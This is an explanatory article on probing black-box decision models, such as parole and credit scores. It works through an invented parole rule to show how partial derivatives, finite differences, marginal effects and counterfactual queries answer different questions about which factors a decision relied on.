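# Explaining a black-box decision model by the partial derivatives of its input factors and by counterfactual queries

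## What does it mean to ask which factors a decision model relied on?

Courts, parole boards and banks use statistical models to help make decisions about people. Such a model computes a number from recorded facts about a person, which may be a handful or several thousand. An official or more code then turns that number into a decision. The person learns the decision and sometimes the number. How the model computed the number is usually hidden, because a company keeps the formula as a trade secret or because the formula is too large for anyone to follow.

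A model of this kind is a *black-box model*, meaning that an outsider can observe its outputs for chosen inputs, but its workings are hidden or too complex to understand. *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) applies the term even to a model whose internals anyone may inspect, if they are too complex for a person to understand.

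A Louisiana law gives much of the parole board's power to an algorithm, and only prisoners with a low-risk rating qualify for parole, according to ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a ‘moderate risk.’* (2025). "We have no idea of how they come up with these scores," one prisoner told ProPublica.

Someone who cannot see how a model works internally can still test it by changing one input, keeping the others fixed and observing the output. This is called *sensitivity analysis*. Two of its forms are the partial derivative, which measures the effect of a very small change, and the counterfactual query, which tests a change of any size. Both lead to statements of the form "the model relied on this factor", but that phrase has several meanings.

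### A parole rule small enough to check by hand

Take an invented rule with three *input factors*, an input factor being one recorded quantity that the model takes in. S is the severity of the offence on a scale from 1 to 10, L is the length of the sentence in years, and M is the number of disciplinary reports in prison. The model computes a *score*:

$$r = 0.4\,S + 0.1\,\min(L, 10) + 0.05\,S\,M$$

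min(L, 10) means the smaller of L and 10, so years beyond the tenth don't change the score. The last term multiplies severity by reports, so each report raises the score more when the offence is more severe. The board's *decision* is to refuse parole if the score r is 3.9 or more and to grant it otherwise.

Prisoner A has S = 6, L = 12 and M = 3. Prisoner B has the same record except for a sentence of 4 years.

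| | Prisoner A | Prisoner B |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, 0.4·S | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Sentence, 0.1·min(L, 10) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Severity times reports, 0.05·S·M | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score r | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Decision | parole refused | released |

The *decision rule* maps every possible input to a decision. In this example, it can be written on one line, but an outsider who has seen only the letters sent to A and B knows its output for just two inputs.

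### What people want from an explanation

What would A be entitled to ask? Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, approached the matter from the legal side. They were a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, and they looked at when American law requires human decision-makers to explain themselves. The occasions varied a great deal: a judge must give reasons for a criminal sentence, while nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. The content varied much less. People who demand an explanation generally want to know whether and how certain factors affected the outcome, and the group boiled this down to three questions, of which a useful explanation should answer at least one:

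- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would a change in a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases come out differently, or two different-looking cases come out the same?

Asking for the main factors lets people check a decision against a list of things that must or must not count, such as a child's interests in a custody case. Asking whether a change would have mattered is more useful for information that has both proper and improper uses; the group's example is race in college admissions. Comparing similar cases tests consistency. A bank may properly consider income, but people would object if it gave income much weight for one applicant and little for a nearly identical one. Prisoner A could ask all three questions, using B as the similar case for the comparison.

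The group's main technical claim is that examiners can find out which factors a model relied on without looking at its internal workings. It reasons that an explanation doesn't need to trace the flow of bits through a computer, just as a judge doesn't need to trace the signals through her neurons to explain a ruling. To find out whether race played a part in a loan decision, an examiner can resubmit the application with only the race changed, and the lender doesn't have to disclose its formula. If the outcome differs, race played a part, and in the group's view the law needs no more than that.

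Doshi-Velez and colleagues attach important conditions. One is that the model has fairly simple *decision boundaries*, which separate the inputs that lead to refusal from those that lead to release. They expect this to hold because developers train models so that tiny changes in input do not cause large changes in output, but they report no test of this expectation on a parole or credit model. Good behaviour under tiny changes also guarantees little about larger ones. The parole score never jumps when sentence length changes, yet an extra year adds 0.1 to the score at four years and nothing at twelve.

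The examiner must also be able to name the factors in advance. A parole form has labelled boxes, but a security camera records only pixels. To test whether a face-recognition system discriminates by gender, an examiner would need a second face that matched the original in everything except gender. If a litigant later thinks of a relevant factor that nobody measured, testing it requires new data. Finally, someone must have kept the inputs. A doctor can often reconstruct her reasons months later, but a computer system keeps no record of a decision unless its designers built one in. If the prison service has overwritten A's record, no one can rerun A's case or test variations of it.

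### The two ways of probing

Write f for the function that computes the score and x = (x₁, …, xₚ) for the factor values of one case. The *partial derivative* of the score with respect to factor j is the rate at which the score changes as that factor changes by a very small amount while the others stay fixed:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x) = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{f(x_1, \dots, x_j + h, \dots, x_p) - f(x_1, \dots, x_p)}{h}$$

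The derivative with respect to sentence length is 0.1 points per year for prisoner B and 0 for prisoner A, whose twelve-year sentence is beyond the cap. The same formula gives different values because, as *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) notes, a derivative depends on the point where the analyst takes it. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), a work on engineering simulations, adds that the method is strictly valid only for variations that are small compared with the scale over which the model's behaviour changes.

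Derivatives address the question about main factors by showing which factors the score is most sensitive to in this particular case, once the analyst has decided how to compare a year of sentence with a point of severity. They don't include the decision threshold, so A cannot tell from a derivative alone whether the decision would have been different.

A *counterfactual query* is a request for the model's output on a real case with one or more factors altered. If the analyst replaces the value of factor j by a new value x′ⱼ, the query returns

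$$f(x_1, \dots, x'_j, \dots, x_p)$$

and comparing this with the threshold gives the decision. Set A's sentence to 4 years and the score is 3.7, which means release. That settles, for this one change, whether altering the factor would have altered the decision. It also answers the question about similar cases, since A and B differ in sentence length and nothing else. Had they differed in five factors, the analyst would have had to copy values from one record to the other singly and in combination, and the answer might not have come down to any single factor.

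A counterfactual *explanation* applies the same idea in reverse. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) starts from the outcome the person wanted and looks for a small change that would have produced it. In the paper's example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan.

### Four senses of "relied on"

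Suppose an official tells prisoner A that a year more or less on the sentence would have made no difference to the score. A's lawyer replies that the length of the sentence cost A parole. Both are right. They are using "relied on" in different senses, and at least four are in circulation:

- the factor affects the score near this case;
- changing the factor would flip this decision;
- the factor affects some decisions somewhere;
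- the factor is used inside the computation.

The official means how the score responds to small changes in the factors near this case, which a partial derivative measures. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) describes such local methods as informative only about one specified location in the space of inputs. The lawyer means that a change would flip the decision, and the query with L = 4 supports the lawyer's claim.

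The two methods can also disagree when a factor affects the score but cannot flip the decision. A prisoner with S = 2, L = 4 and M = 0 has a score of 1.2. Each extra year up to the tenth adds 0.1, so sentence length affects the score near this case. But a longer sentence can raise the score only to 1.8, far below 3.9, so no sentence length would flip the decision. Whether a factor "would flip" a decision also depends on how far the analyst may move it. Wachter and colleagues point out that the smallest change is not always the most helpful to report, because some facts about a person cannot change and some changes are unlikely in practice.

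The claim that a factor affects some decisions is about the decision rule as a whole, not any particular prisoner. One pair of inputs that differ only in that factor and lead to different decisions proves the claim, and A and B are such a pair for sentence length. Failing to find a pair proves very little unless the analyst has tried every input or has seen the formula. *Global* sensitivity analysis also examines the rule as a whole, by varying many factors at once over their whole range. It is usually used to study the score, but one of its techniques, Monte Carlo filtering, comes close to studying decisions. As Scholbeck and colleagues describe it, the analyst runs the model on random inputs and separates those whose outputs fall in a region of interest from the rest. For the parole rule, that region would be every score of 3.9 or more. SAInT, the program presented in *A Visual Tool for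 Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025), gives people without programming skills both a local analysis of single predictions and a global one across a dataset.

Use inside the computation is the hardest of the four to establish from outside. For prisoner A, the computation uses sentence length, which contributes 1.0 of the 4.3 points even though the derivative is zero. Suppose a programmer rewrites the rule so that it first adds a point for prisoners over sixty and then subtracts it. The program uses age, but no query about the score or the decision can reveal this. Wachter and colleagues say that counterfactuals describe how a decision depends on external facts and do not convey the algorithm's internal state or logic. The same is true of a derivative estimated from outputs. A person who objects to a model having a piece of information, whatever the model does with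 it, needs the code or the documentation.

The three questions that Doshi-Velez and colleagues pose are almost entirely about reliance on factors in one case or a pair of cases. They suit a court with a single complainant before it better than they suit legislators or regulators, who mostly want to know the model's general rule.

### Where the idea came from

Probing a model by varying its inputs is much older than the use of algorithms in parole decisions. In *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024) suggest 1905 as a starting date, when the statistician Karl Pearson proposed a measure of the non-linear relation between two variables. Ronald Fisher's work on the design of experiments followed in the 1920s and 1930s. Factorial designs, which vary several factors together to detect their joint effects, spread in the 1950s. From the 1980s, cheap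 computing let researchers run experiments on large computer models as well as in fields and laboratories.

The earliest way to analyse such models, according to Iooss and Lemaître (2014) in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, was to choose a nominal value for each input, such as its mean, and compute the partial derivatives there. Climate scientists, oceanographers and hydrologists still do this for large systems. From the late 1980s statisticians developed global methods because these local ones assumed that the model was close to linear. In a linear model the derivative is the same everywhere, so it describes the model's sensitivity completely. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), a systematic review, confirmed that the model was linear in only 8% of the cases it examined, and more than half of the papers used clearly non-linear models. Tarantola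 and colleagues find that local methods still dominate in practically every discipline.

Machine learning developed largely apart from this work, and Scholbeck and colleagues complain that its researchers reinvented several of the older field's tools under new names. In the 1980s and 1990s, builders of expert systems had already explained conclusions by removing pieces of evidence and seeing what changed. But the usual practice with trained classifiers was to report which inputs mattered on average over the whole dataset. The step that matters most here came in 2009, when *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, by Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, proposed a way to explain each case individually. It defines the explanation of a case as the *gradient*, at that case, of the model's probability for one of two classes. The gradient is the list of that probability's partial derivatives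 with respect to each input. A positive entry means that a slight increase in that input would raise the probability.

Baehrens and colleagues tested the gradient method on a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA. They trained the model on 2,000 compounds and tested it on another 4,512, describing each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures. Chemists already knew that ten of these substructures cause mutations, and nine of the ten showed the expected positive gradients across the test compounds. This result is reassuring about the method, but the gradients describe only the model, and they stress that the model may not have captured the true situation.

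Steroids showed why it was worth looking at individual cases. Epoxides, one of the ten substructures, raised the predicted probability in almost all the other compounds that contained them, but in almost all the steroids that contained them the gradient was just below zero. Chemists had known since 1983 that steroids are immune to the effect of epoxides, but an average over all compounds would have hidden this exception. The same paper also notes that where the predicted probability is flat, the gradient is zero and gives no meaningful explanation, a difficulty that also arises for prisoner A.

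## How is a partial derivative of a decision model computed and read?

Anyone who has the formula of the parole rule can work out its derivatives by hand. To differentiate with respect to severity, treat sentence length and reports as constants. The term 0.4·S contributes 0.4, the sentence term contributes nothing because S doesn't appear in it, and 0.05·S·M contributes 0.05·M. The same procedure gives the other two:

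$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial S} = 0.4 + 0.05\,M \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial M} = 0.05\,S \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial L} = \begin{cases} 0.1 & \text{if } L < 10 \\ 0 & \text{if } L > 10 \end{cases}$$

Filling in the two prisoners' records gives these values:

| Derivative of the score | Prisoner A (L = 12) | Prisoner B (L = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| per point of severity | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| per year of sentence | 0 | 0.1 |
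| per disciplinary report | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The zero for A's sentence length is a case of *saturation*, where changing a factor within some region doesn't change the score, although it does elsewhere. The derivative would also be zero if the model ignored sentence length altogether, so an analyst needs a record like B's, on the other side of the cap, to rule that out.

The derivative for severity contains M, and the derivative for reports contains S. This is an *interaction*: one factor's effect depends on the value of another. Each point of severity adds 0.55 to the model's output for A, who has three reports, but 0.4 for a prisoner with none. A single derivative value gives the effect at the current values of the other factors and does not show that the effect would differ at other values.

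### With the code: automatic differentiation

A model with thousands of terms is too large to differentiate by hand. If the analyst can run its code, a computer can do the work by *automatic differentiation*. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, explain the idea. Every numerical program is a chain of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and logarithms, whose derivatives are known. The software runs the program as usual, but alongside each intermediate value it also computes how fast that value changes with the chosen input. The chain rule of calculus supplies each new rate from the earlier ones. For prisoner A and severity, the run looks like this:

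| Quantity | Value | Rate of change with severity |
|---|---|---|
| S | 6 | 1 |
| 0.4·S | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1·min(L, 10) | 1.0 | 0 |
| S·M | 18 | 3 |
| 0.05·S·M | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Score r | 4.3 | 0.55 |

This forward version needs one run for each factor. A backward version starts from the score and works back to all the inputs in a single pass. Developers use this method, called *backpropagation*, to train neural networks, so anyone who has such a network can usually get every derivative with little computation. The results are as accurate as the computer's arithmetic allows.

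The parole score has a kink at a sentence of exactly ten years, where the slope is 0.1 on the left and 0 on the right, so no single derivative exists. The software returns a number anyway. According to *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020), the popular systems TensorFlow and PyTorch give 0 as the derivative of max(0, x) at x = 0. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) points out that any value from 0 to 1 would be legitimate there.

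Under that convention, the parole rule's derivative at ten years depends on how the programmer writes the cap. Two possible versions are 10 − max(0, 10 − L) and L − max(0, L − 10), which are equal for every L. But at ten years the software would report a derivative of 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so a prisoner with a ten-year sentence could get either explanation. It is safer to report both slopes, which show that another year would add nothing and a year less would take off 0.1.

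*Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Mikulski and Uhl, 2026) shows, for networks that solve physics equations, that differentiating many cases at once can also produce errors. The usual shortcut in effect differentiates the sum of all the cases' outputs. This gives each case its own derivative only if no case's output depends on another case's inputs. Some networks break that condition, for instance by rescaling each case according to the average of its batch, and the shortcut then gives wrong derivatives without warning. An auditor can catch such errors by recomputing a few derivatives independently of the code.

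### With queries only: finite differences

A prisoner's lawyer will rarely have the code. A *finite difference* estimates a derivative from the scores at two nearby inputs, and the central version takes a step of size h in each direction:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x) \approx \frac{f(x_1, \dots, x_j + h, \dots, x_p) - f(x_1, \dots, x_j - h, \dots, x_p)}{2h}$$

Prisoner A's partial derivatives can be estimated with steps of one unit. The score is 4.6 with four reports and 4.0 with two, so the estimate for reports is (4.6 − 4.0) / 2 = 0.30. Severities of 7 and 5 give scores of 4.85 and 3.75, so the estimate for severity is 0.55. Sentences of 13 and 11 years both give 4.3, so the estimate for sentence length is 0. These six queries recover A's whole column in the first table.

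A central difference takes two queries per factor. A *forward* difference, which subtracts f(x) from f(x + h) and divides by h, is less accurate but needs only one new query per factor, because every factor shares the starting case f(x). The number of queries grows with the number of factors in both methods, so *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) recommends finite differences mainly for black-box functions with few inputs and for checking other derivative code. They are practical for a parole form with a dozen boxes, but not for an image with a million pixels.

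### How large should the step be?

The definition of a derivative involves a vanishingly small change, so it might seem best to make h as small as possible. Two kinds of error pull in opposite directions. *Truncation error* comes from h not being zero. If the score is smooth, expanding it around x and subtracting gives

$$\frac{f(x+h) - f(x-h)}{2h} = f'(x) + \frac{h^2}{6}\, f'''(x) + \dots$$

so halving the step cuts this error to about a quarter. For a forward difference the leading error is (h/2)·f″(x), which only halves.

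The other error comes from the scores themselves. Computers round numbers, vendors round them further before they print them, and some models add random noise. If each score may be off by as much as δ, the difference between two scores may be off by 2δ, and dividing by 2h leaves an error of up to δ/h. Halving the step doubles it. With K as a bound on the size of the third derivative, the total error is at most

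$$\frac{K h^2}{6} + \frac{\delta}{h}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad h = \left(\frac{3\delta}{K}\right)^{1/3}$$

*On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (Shi, Xuan and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula for random noise, with the noise's standard deviation in place of δ. A plot of the error against the step is V-shaped. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (Howard, Qi and Silva, 2026) gives the step with the smallest error as about 10⁻⁵ when rounding in double-precision arithmetic is the only disturbance. When the outputs are noisy, the best step grows with the cube root of the noise, so if the noise is a thousand times larger, the best step is ten times larger.

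A step of 10⁻⁵ years is about five minutes, and no parole form records sentences that finely. Coarse outputs are a bigger obstacle in practice. Suppose the board prints scores to one decimal place, and the true derivative for sentence length at B is 0.1. With h = 0.4 years, the true scores are 3.74 and 3.66. Both print as 3.7, so the estimate is 0, which would wrongly suggest that sentence length doesn't affect B's score. With h = 0.6, the true scores are 3.76 and 3.64, which print as 3.8 and 3.6, and the estimate is 0.17. With h = 1, the true scores are 3.8 and 3.6, which print unchanged, and the estimate is the correct 0.1.

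The formula for the best step also contains K, which an outsider doesn't know. Mikulski and Uhl instead try a range of steps, for instance 50, and keep the one that best matches automatic differentiation. With these steps, finite differences were as accurate as automatic differentiation on all four of their physics problems. This is encouraging, but someone who can only query the model has no exact derivative to compare the results with.

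Guessing K from the model's behaviour at one point is risky, because the point may be unusually flat. Shi and colleagues give an example with a forward difference, where the best step depends on the second derivative in the same way. Their function contains an exponential and is almost flat at the starting point, with so little curvature that the formula gives a step of about 20.5. The exponential is very large at that distance, so the estimated derivative is 3.8 billion, while the true one is −0.0007.

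Prisoner A's record is a gentle version of the same trap. The score is perfectly flat at twelve years, so nothing there warns against a long step. These are the central differences for sentence length:

| Step h, in years | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences compared | 11 and 13 | 10 and 14 | 9 and 15 | 8 and 16 | 7 and 17 |
| Estimated derivative | 0 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.03 |

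The estimate at h = 5 is the average slope between 7 and 17 years. Only three of those ten years lie below the cap, so the estimate falls between the slope at A's record, which is 0, and the slope below the cap, which is 0.1. Trying several steps is still worth the extra queries. If the estimates agree, the score is probably close to straight over that range, and if they drift, as they do here from h = 3, it bends somewhere. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) describes automatic versions of this. An older one keeps shrinking the step while successive estimates get closer together, and the paper's own method uses bisection to find the step at which the two kinds of error balance.

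Changing the step size does not fix the central difference at a kink. For a sentence of ten years, the central difference is 0.05 with both h = 1 and h = 0.001, halfway between the actual slopes on either side, 0 and 0.1. The forward and backward differences, computed separately, give these two slopes.

### Comparing years with reports

The size of a derivative depends on the units of its input. B's derivative for sentence length is 0.1 points per year, but if the prison service recorded sentences in months, it would be 0.0083 points per month, even though the model and the prisoner were unchanged. Ranking B's raw derivatives puts severity first at 0.55, reports second at 0.30 and sentence length last at 0.1, but this treats a point of severity and a year in prison as equally large changes.

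A common remedy is to multiply each derivative by the factor's standard deviation, which measures how widely the factor varies among prisoners. Suppose the standard deviations are 2 points of severity, 3 reports and 10 years:

| Factor | Derivative at B | Standard deviation | Product | Actual change in score after a step of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.55 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Sentence length | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
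| Reports | 0.30 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ranked by the products, sentence length comes above reports, but the last column shows why this ranking is fragile. A ten-year step takes B's sentence from 4 to 14 years, past the cap, so the score rises by only 0.6 and sentence length drops back to last place. Scaling makes the factors comparable only if the slope stays constant over the whole step.

The standard deviations also depend on the population. In a prison where nearly everyone serves between three and five years, sentence length would have a small standard deviation and would rank last for B under the same rule. Anyone who presents such a ranking should state the units and population used. The zero derivative at prisoner A stays zero whichever units and population are chosen.

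### Scores and probabilities

Many models pass their score through a further function that turns it into a probability. The commonest choice is the logistic function. If z is the score, then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j} = p\,(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_j}$$

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.0099 when p = 0.99. If each point of severity adds 0.55 to z, the derivative of the probability is 0.14 per point for a prisoner with a probability of 0.5. For one with a probability of 0.99 it is 0.005, about 25 times smaller, even though severity adds the same amount to z in both cases. Every factor therefore seems to matter less as the probability approaches 0 or 1.

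Within one case, the same factor p(1 − p) multiplies every derivative, so it does not change their ranking. It does distort comparisons between people, and it makes straight-line extrapolation from the slope misleading. To bring p down from 0.99 to 0.5, z has to fall by about 4.6, which takes a little over 8 points at 0.55 each. Extrapolating from the slope of the probability at 0.99 would give 90 points.

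The R routine described in *marginal_effects function* can differentiate either the score or the predicted outcome. It uses the predicted outcome by default, which for a logistic model is the probability. An explanation should therefore state which of the two it differentiates. The score is usually easier to read for a logistic model, but this doesn't hold for every model. Baehrens and colleagues preferred probabilities partly because of support vector machines, classifiers whose raw output can depend on how similar a case is to the training examples. Far from all of those examples, the output returns toward zero, so its slope there points in the wrong direction.

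### Models that change in jumps

The explanation so far assumes a score that changes gradually, but many of the models that banks use to assess credit don't produce one. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) covers one such type, *gradient-boosted decision trees*, and the bank's need to explain a refusal based on them. A decision tree sorts a case by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past year, until the case reaches a *leaf* that holds a number. The model adds up the numbers from the leaves that the case reaches in all its trees, as *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) sets out. A small change in an input therefore leaves the score the same unless it changes the answer to one of the questions.

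As any one factor changes, the score of a tree-based model stays constant over a range and then jumps. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) shows that the effects of every factor and every combination of factors have this form. The derivative is zero where the score is constant and doesn't exist where it jumps. Nearly every case therefore has a zero derivative for every factor, including the factors that decide most outcomes, whereas Prisoner A had one only for a factor that was past its cap.

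Smaller steps make the estimates worse near an edge. Suppose a tree model's score jumps by 0.3 when the prison sentence passes five years and is flat on either side. For a prisoner with a sentence of exactly five years, the central difference is 0.15 with a step of one year, 1.5 with a tenth of a year and 15 with a hundredth. The estimate grows without limit as the step shrinks, and no value is more correct than another.

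Other common designs have the same problem:

- **Points-based risk scores.** A sheet might give 2 points for an age under 25, 1 point up to 40 and none after that. The total is flat inside each band and jumps at its edge.
- **Yes-or-no outputs.** If the board discloses only its decisions, the output for A is "refused" at 4.3 and also at every score down to 3.9. The derivative is zero even for severity. Automatic differentiation doesn't help, since it follows only the numerical operations and, as Baydin and colleagues put it, is blind to the program's branching.
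- **Categorical factors.** No offence is slightly more burglary than fraud, so a small change has no meaning.

For classifiers that output only a label, Baehrens and colleagues proposed differentiating a smooth approximation of the classifier. They estimate the probability of each label at a point from the labels the classifier gives to surrounding cases, with more weight on nearer ones. They choose how quickly the weight falls with distance so that the approximation disagrees with the classifier as rarely as possible. On a dataset of 150 iris flowers, the best approximation disagreed with the classifier in 3% of cases, and its gradients indicated that one species has smaller petals than *Iris versicolor* and another has larger ones.

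This works well with four measurements per flower. Baehrens and colleagues warn that fitting the stand-in takes care when there are many factors, although an analyst can create as much data as needed by querying the classifier. The gradients describe the stand-in, so they are reliable only to the extent that it agrees with the real model near the case in question.

### Marginal effects and finite steps

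A simpler way out is to give up on very small changes. Econometricians, who have long had to interpret models that aren't linear, report *marginal effects*. Often they mean partial derivatives by this, and the title of one software manual page, marginaleffects' *Slopes (aka Partial derivatives, Marginal Effects, or Trends)*, treats the terms as synonyms. But the name also covers the change in the prediction after a step of definite size. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, call this a *forward marginal effect*:

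$$\text{fME} = f(x_1, \dots, x_j + h, \dots, x_p) - f(x)$$

This is the exact change in the score, in points, for a stated change in the record. It isn't divided by h, unlike a finite difference used to estimate a derivative.

They argue for replacing derivatives with finite differences, mainly because people misread derivatives. Someone who learns that the derivative is 0.1 per year will assume that one more year adds 0.1 to the score. For a prisoner with nine and a half years, the derivative is 0.1, but another year adds only 0.05, because half of it lies beyond the cap. Using derivatives therefore doesn't avoid the choice of a step, since the reader will assume one anyway. The argument is strong for explanations addressed to the person concerned. It is weaker for an auditor who wants to know exactly where the score is flat, as at A's record, and is therefore interested in the local slope.

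Finite steps also work on tree models, whose output changes only in jumps, provided that the steps are long enough to cross a jump. By default, marginaleffects uses a step of one ten-thousandth of the factor's range in the data, so if prison sentences run from 1 to 41 years, the step is about a day and a half. The default in the package described by *Generalized Kernel Regularized Least Squares* (2022) depends on the precision of the computer's arithmetic and would be a matter of seconds. Both defaults suit a smooth model, but on a tree model they would return zero for almost everyone.

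Scholbeck and colleagues say that the size of the step should depend on the question and on the factor's units. A year is natural for a prison sentence. Where no natural unit exists, the step can be one standard deviation or a fraction of the spread between typical values. For categorical factors, the established practice is to set the factor to a reference category, regardless of the person's actual category, and then switch it to each of the others. Scholbeck and colleagues object that this compares two invented records. They would compare the person's actual record with a copy in which only the category is changed, so that a prisoner convicted of fraud learns how the score would differ if the conviction had been for burglary.

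The analyst also has to choose the factor values at which to compute the derivative. *FormulaCompiler.jl and Margins.jl* (2026) distinguishes effects averaged over a population, effects at the mean of every factor, and effects at chosen reference values. These are all equal if the model is linear and has no interactions. A prisoner contesting a refusal needs the effect at the values in the record the board used.

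One drawback of a long step is that it hides how the score changes along the way. Cutting A's sentence from 12 years to 4 lowers the score by 0.6, an average of 0.075 per year, but the first two years off change nothing and each of the other six lowers it by 0.1. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore propose reporting how close the score's path is to a straight line. Their measure works like the R² of a regression. It compares the score's squared distance from a straight line between the endpoints with its squared distance from its own average along the path. A value of 1 means that the path is straight. For A's eight-year cut, the value is about 0.81.

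The other drawback of a long step is that it may end at a record unlike any the model learned from. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a tree-based model on data in which a single factor ran from −5 to 5 and the outcome was its square. For cases above 4, a step of one unit went outside the range of the data, and the effects became erratic and were no longer a reliable guide to how the factor and the outcome were related. They advise shortening any such step until it ends inside the data. The parole rule also limits the possible steps. If a prisoner's offence already has a severity of 10, the maximum on the form, the analyst can only ask what a less serious offence would have scored.

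## What do counterfactual queries show that derivatives miss?

Prisoner A's derivative for sentence length is zero, but the same record with a five-year sentence scores 3.8, and the board would have released A. Only sentences shorter than six years would have changed the decision, and the derivative at twelve years contains no information about them.

Other changes to A's record would also have brought release, and some that look helpful would not:

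| Change to A's record | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | parole refused |
| Sentence from 12 years to 5 | 3.8 | released |
| Severity from 6 to 5 | 3.75 | released |
| Reports from 3 to 1 | 3.7 | released |
| Reports from 3 to 2 | 4.0 | parole refused |
| Sentence from 12 years to 8 | 4.1 | parole refused |
| Reports to 2 and sentence to 8 | 3.8 | released |

Someone who knows the threshold can predict part of this table from A's derivatives. To get below 3.9, the score has to fall by more than 0.4. At 0.55 per point, one point of severity is enough, and at 0.30 per report, it takes two reports. Both predictions are exact because the score is linear in each of those factors. For sentence length, the derivative wrongly predicts that no reduction would help. The derivatives also predict a score of 4.0 for two reports and eight years, when the real score is 3.8.

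That joint change is also easy to overlook if its parts are tested separately. An analyst who only removed one report, then only cut the sentence to eight years, would see two refusals and might conclude that neither change could make a difference, even though the two together reverse the decision.

### Finding the threshold from yes-or-no answers

Counterfactual queries still work when the board discloses only its decisions and every derivative is therefore zero. One way to use them is *bisection*. The analyst starts with a range of sentence lengths, here 0 to 12 years, and expects release at one end and refusal at the other. The analyst then repeatedly queries the middle of the range and keeps the half in which the decision must change.

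| Sentence queried, in years | Decision | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | parole refused | 0 to 6 |
| 3 | released | 3 to 6 |
| 4.5 | released | 4.5 to 6 |
| 5.25 | released | 5.25 to 6 |

Four answers place the threshold between 5.25 and 6 years. The actual threshold is exactly 6, where A would score 3.9 and the board would still refuse parole. Each query halves the range, so eight would narrow twelve years to about 17 days.

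Bisection needs the decision to change only once within the range. Suppose a different model released prisoners with sentences of two to four years and refused everyone else. Queries at 6, 3, 4.5 and 3.75 years would close in on the edge at four but would not reveal the other edge at two. A few extra queries spread across the range are an easy way to check for other edges.

The analyst can compare factors this way without seeing any scores. If the model accepts fractions, bisection puts A's threshold at a severity of about 5.27, or at about 1.67 reports, so severity would have to fall by 0.73 points or reports by 1.33. Both changes lower the score by the same amount, so a point of severity counts for about 1.8 reports, which is also the ratio of A's two derivatives, 0.55 and 0.30. The sentence would have to fall by six years, so on the way to the threshold a point of severity counts for about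 eight years of sentence, a figure that can't be calculated from the derivatives because the one for sentence is zero.

### The nearest counterfactual

With so many changes that would flip a decision, someone has to choose which to report. Wachter and colleagues choose the smallest. Write x for the person's record, x′ for an altered record and y′ for the score the person wanted. They look for the altered record that solves

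$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term grows as the altered record's score moves away from the target, and d grows as the altered record moves away from the real one. λ sets how heavily a miss counts. In practice, the computer minimises the expression for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. For A, the target could be 3.8.

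The distance d has to put years, reports and points of severity on one scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD is the *median absolute deviation*. To compute it for sentence length, find the median sentence in a population, then find how far each person's sentence is from that median, and take the median of those distances. A few extreme records affect it less than they affect a standard deviation. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squared ones, also tends to produce answers that alter only one or two factors, which are easier to explain to the person concerned.

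Suppose the MADs are 1 point of severity, 2 reports and 7 years, and the factors can change only in whole units. The middle column gives the distances. The last column gives them for a prison with more varied sentences, where the MAD for sentence length is 10 years.

| Change that brings release | Distance, MAD of 7 years | Distance, MAD of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Severity to 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports to 1 | 1 | 1 |
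| Sentence to 5 years | 1 | 0.7 |
| Reports to 2 and sentence to 8 years | 1.07 | 0.9 |

A's record and the parole rule are the same in both prisons, but the nearest explanations differ. Three different explanations tie for nearest in one prison, while in the other the nearest is the one that cites the sentence.

The flat region that made the derivative misleading can also hinder the search for the nearest record. Wachter and colleagues use an optimiser that follows derivatives downhill. If it started from A's own record, it would never shorten the sentence, because the slope there is zero. But they start each run from different random values and keep the best result, and any start below ten years would let the search use sentence length. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* that when a model has no usable derivatives, the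 analyst can use search methods that need only its outputs.

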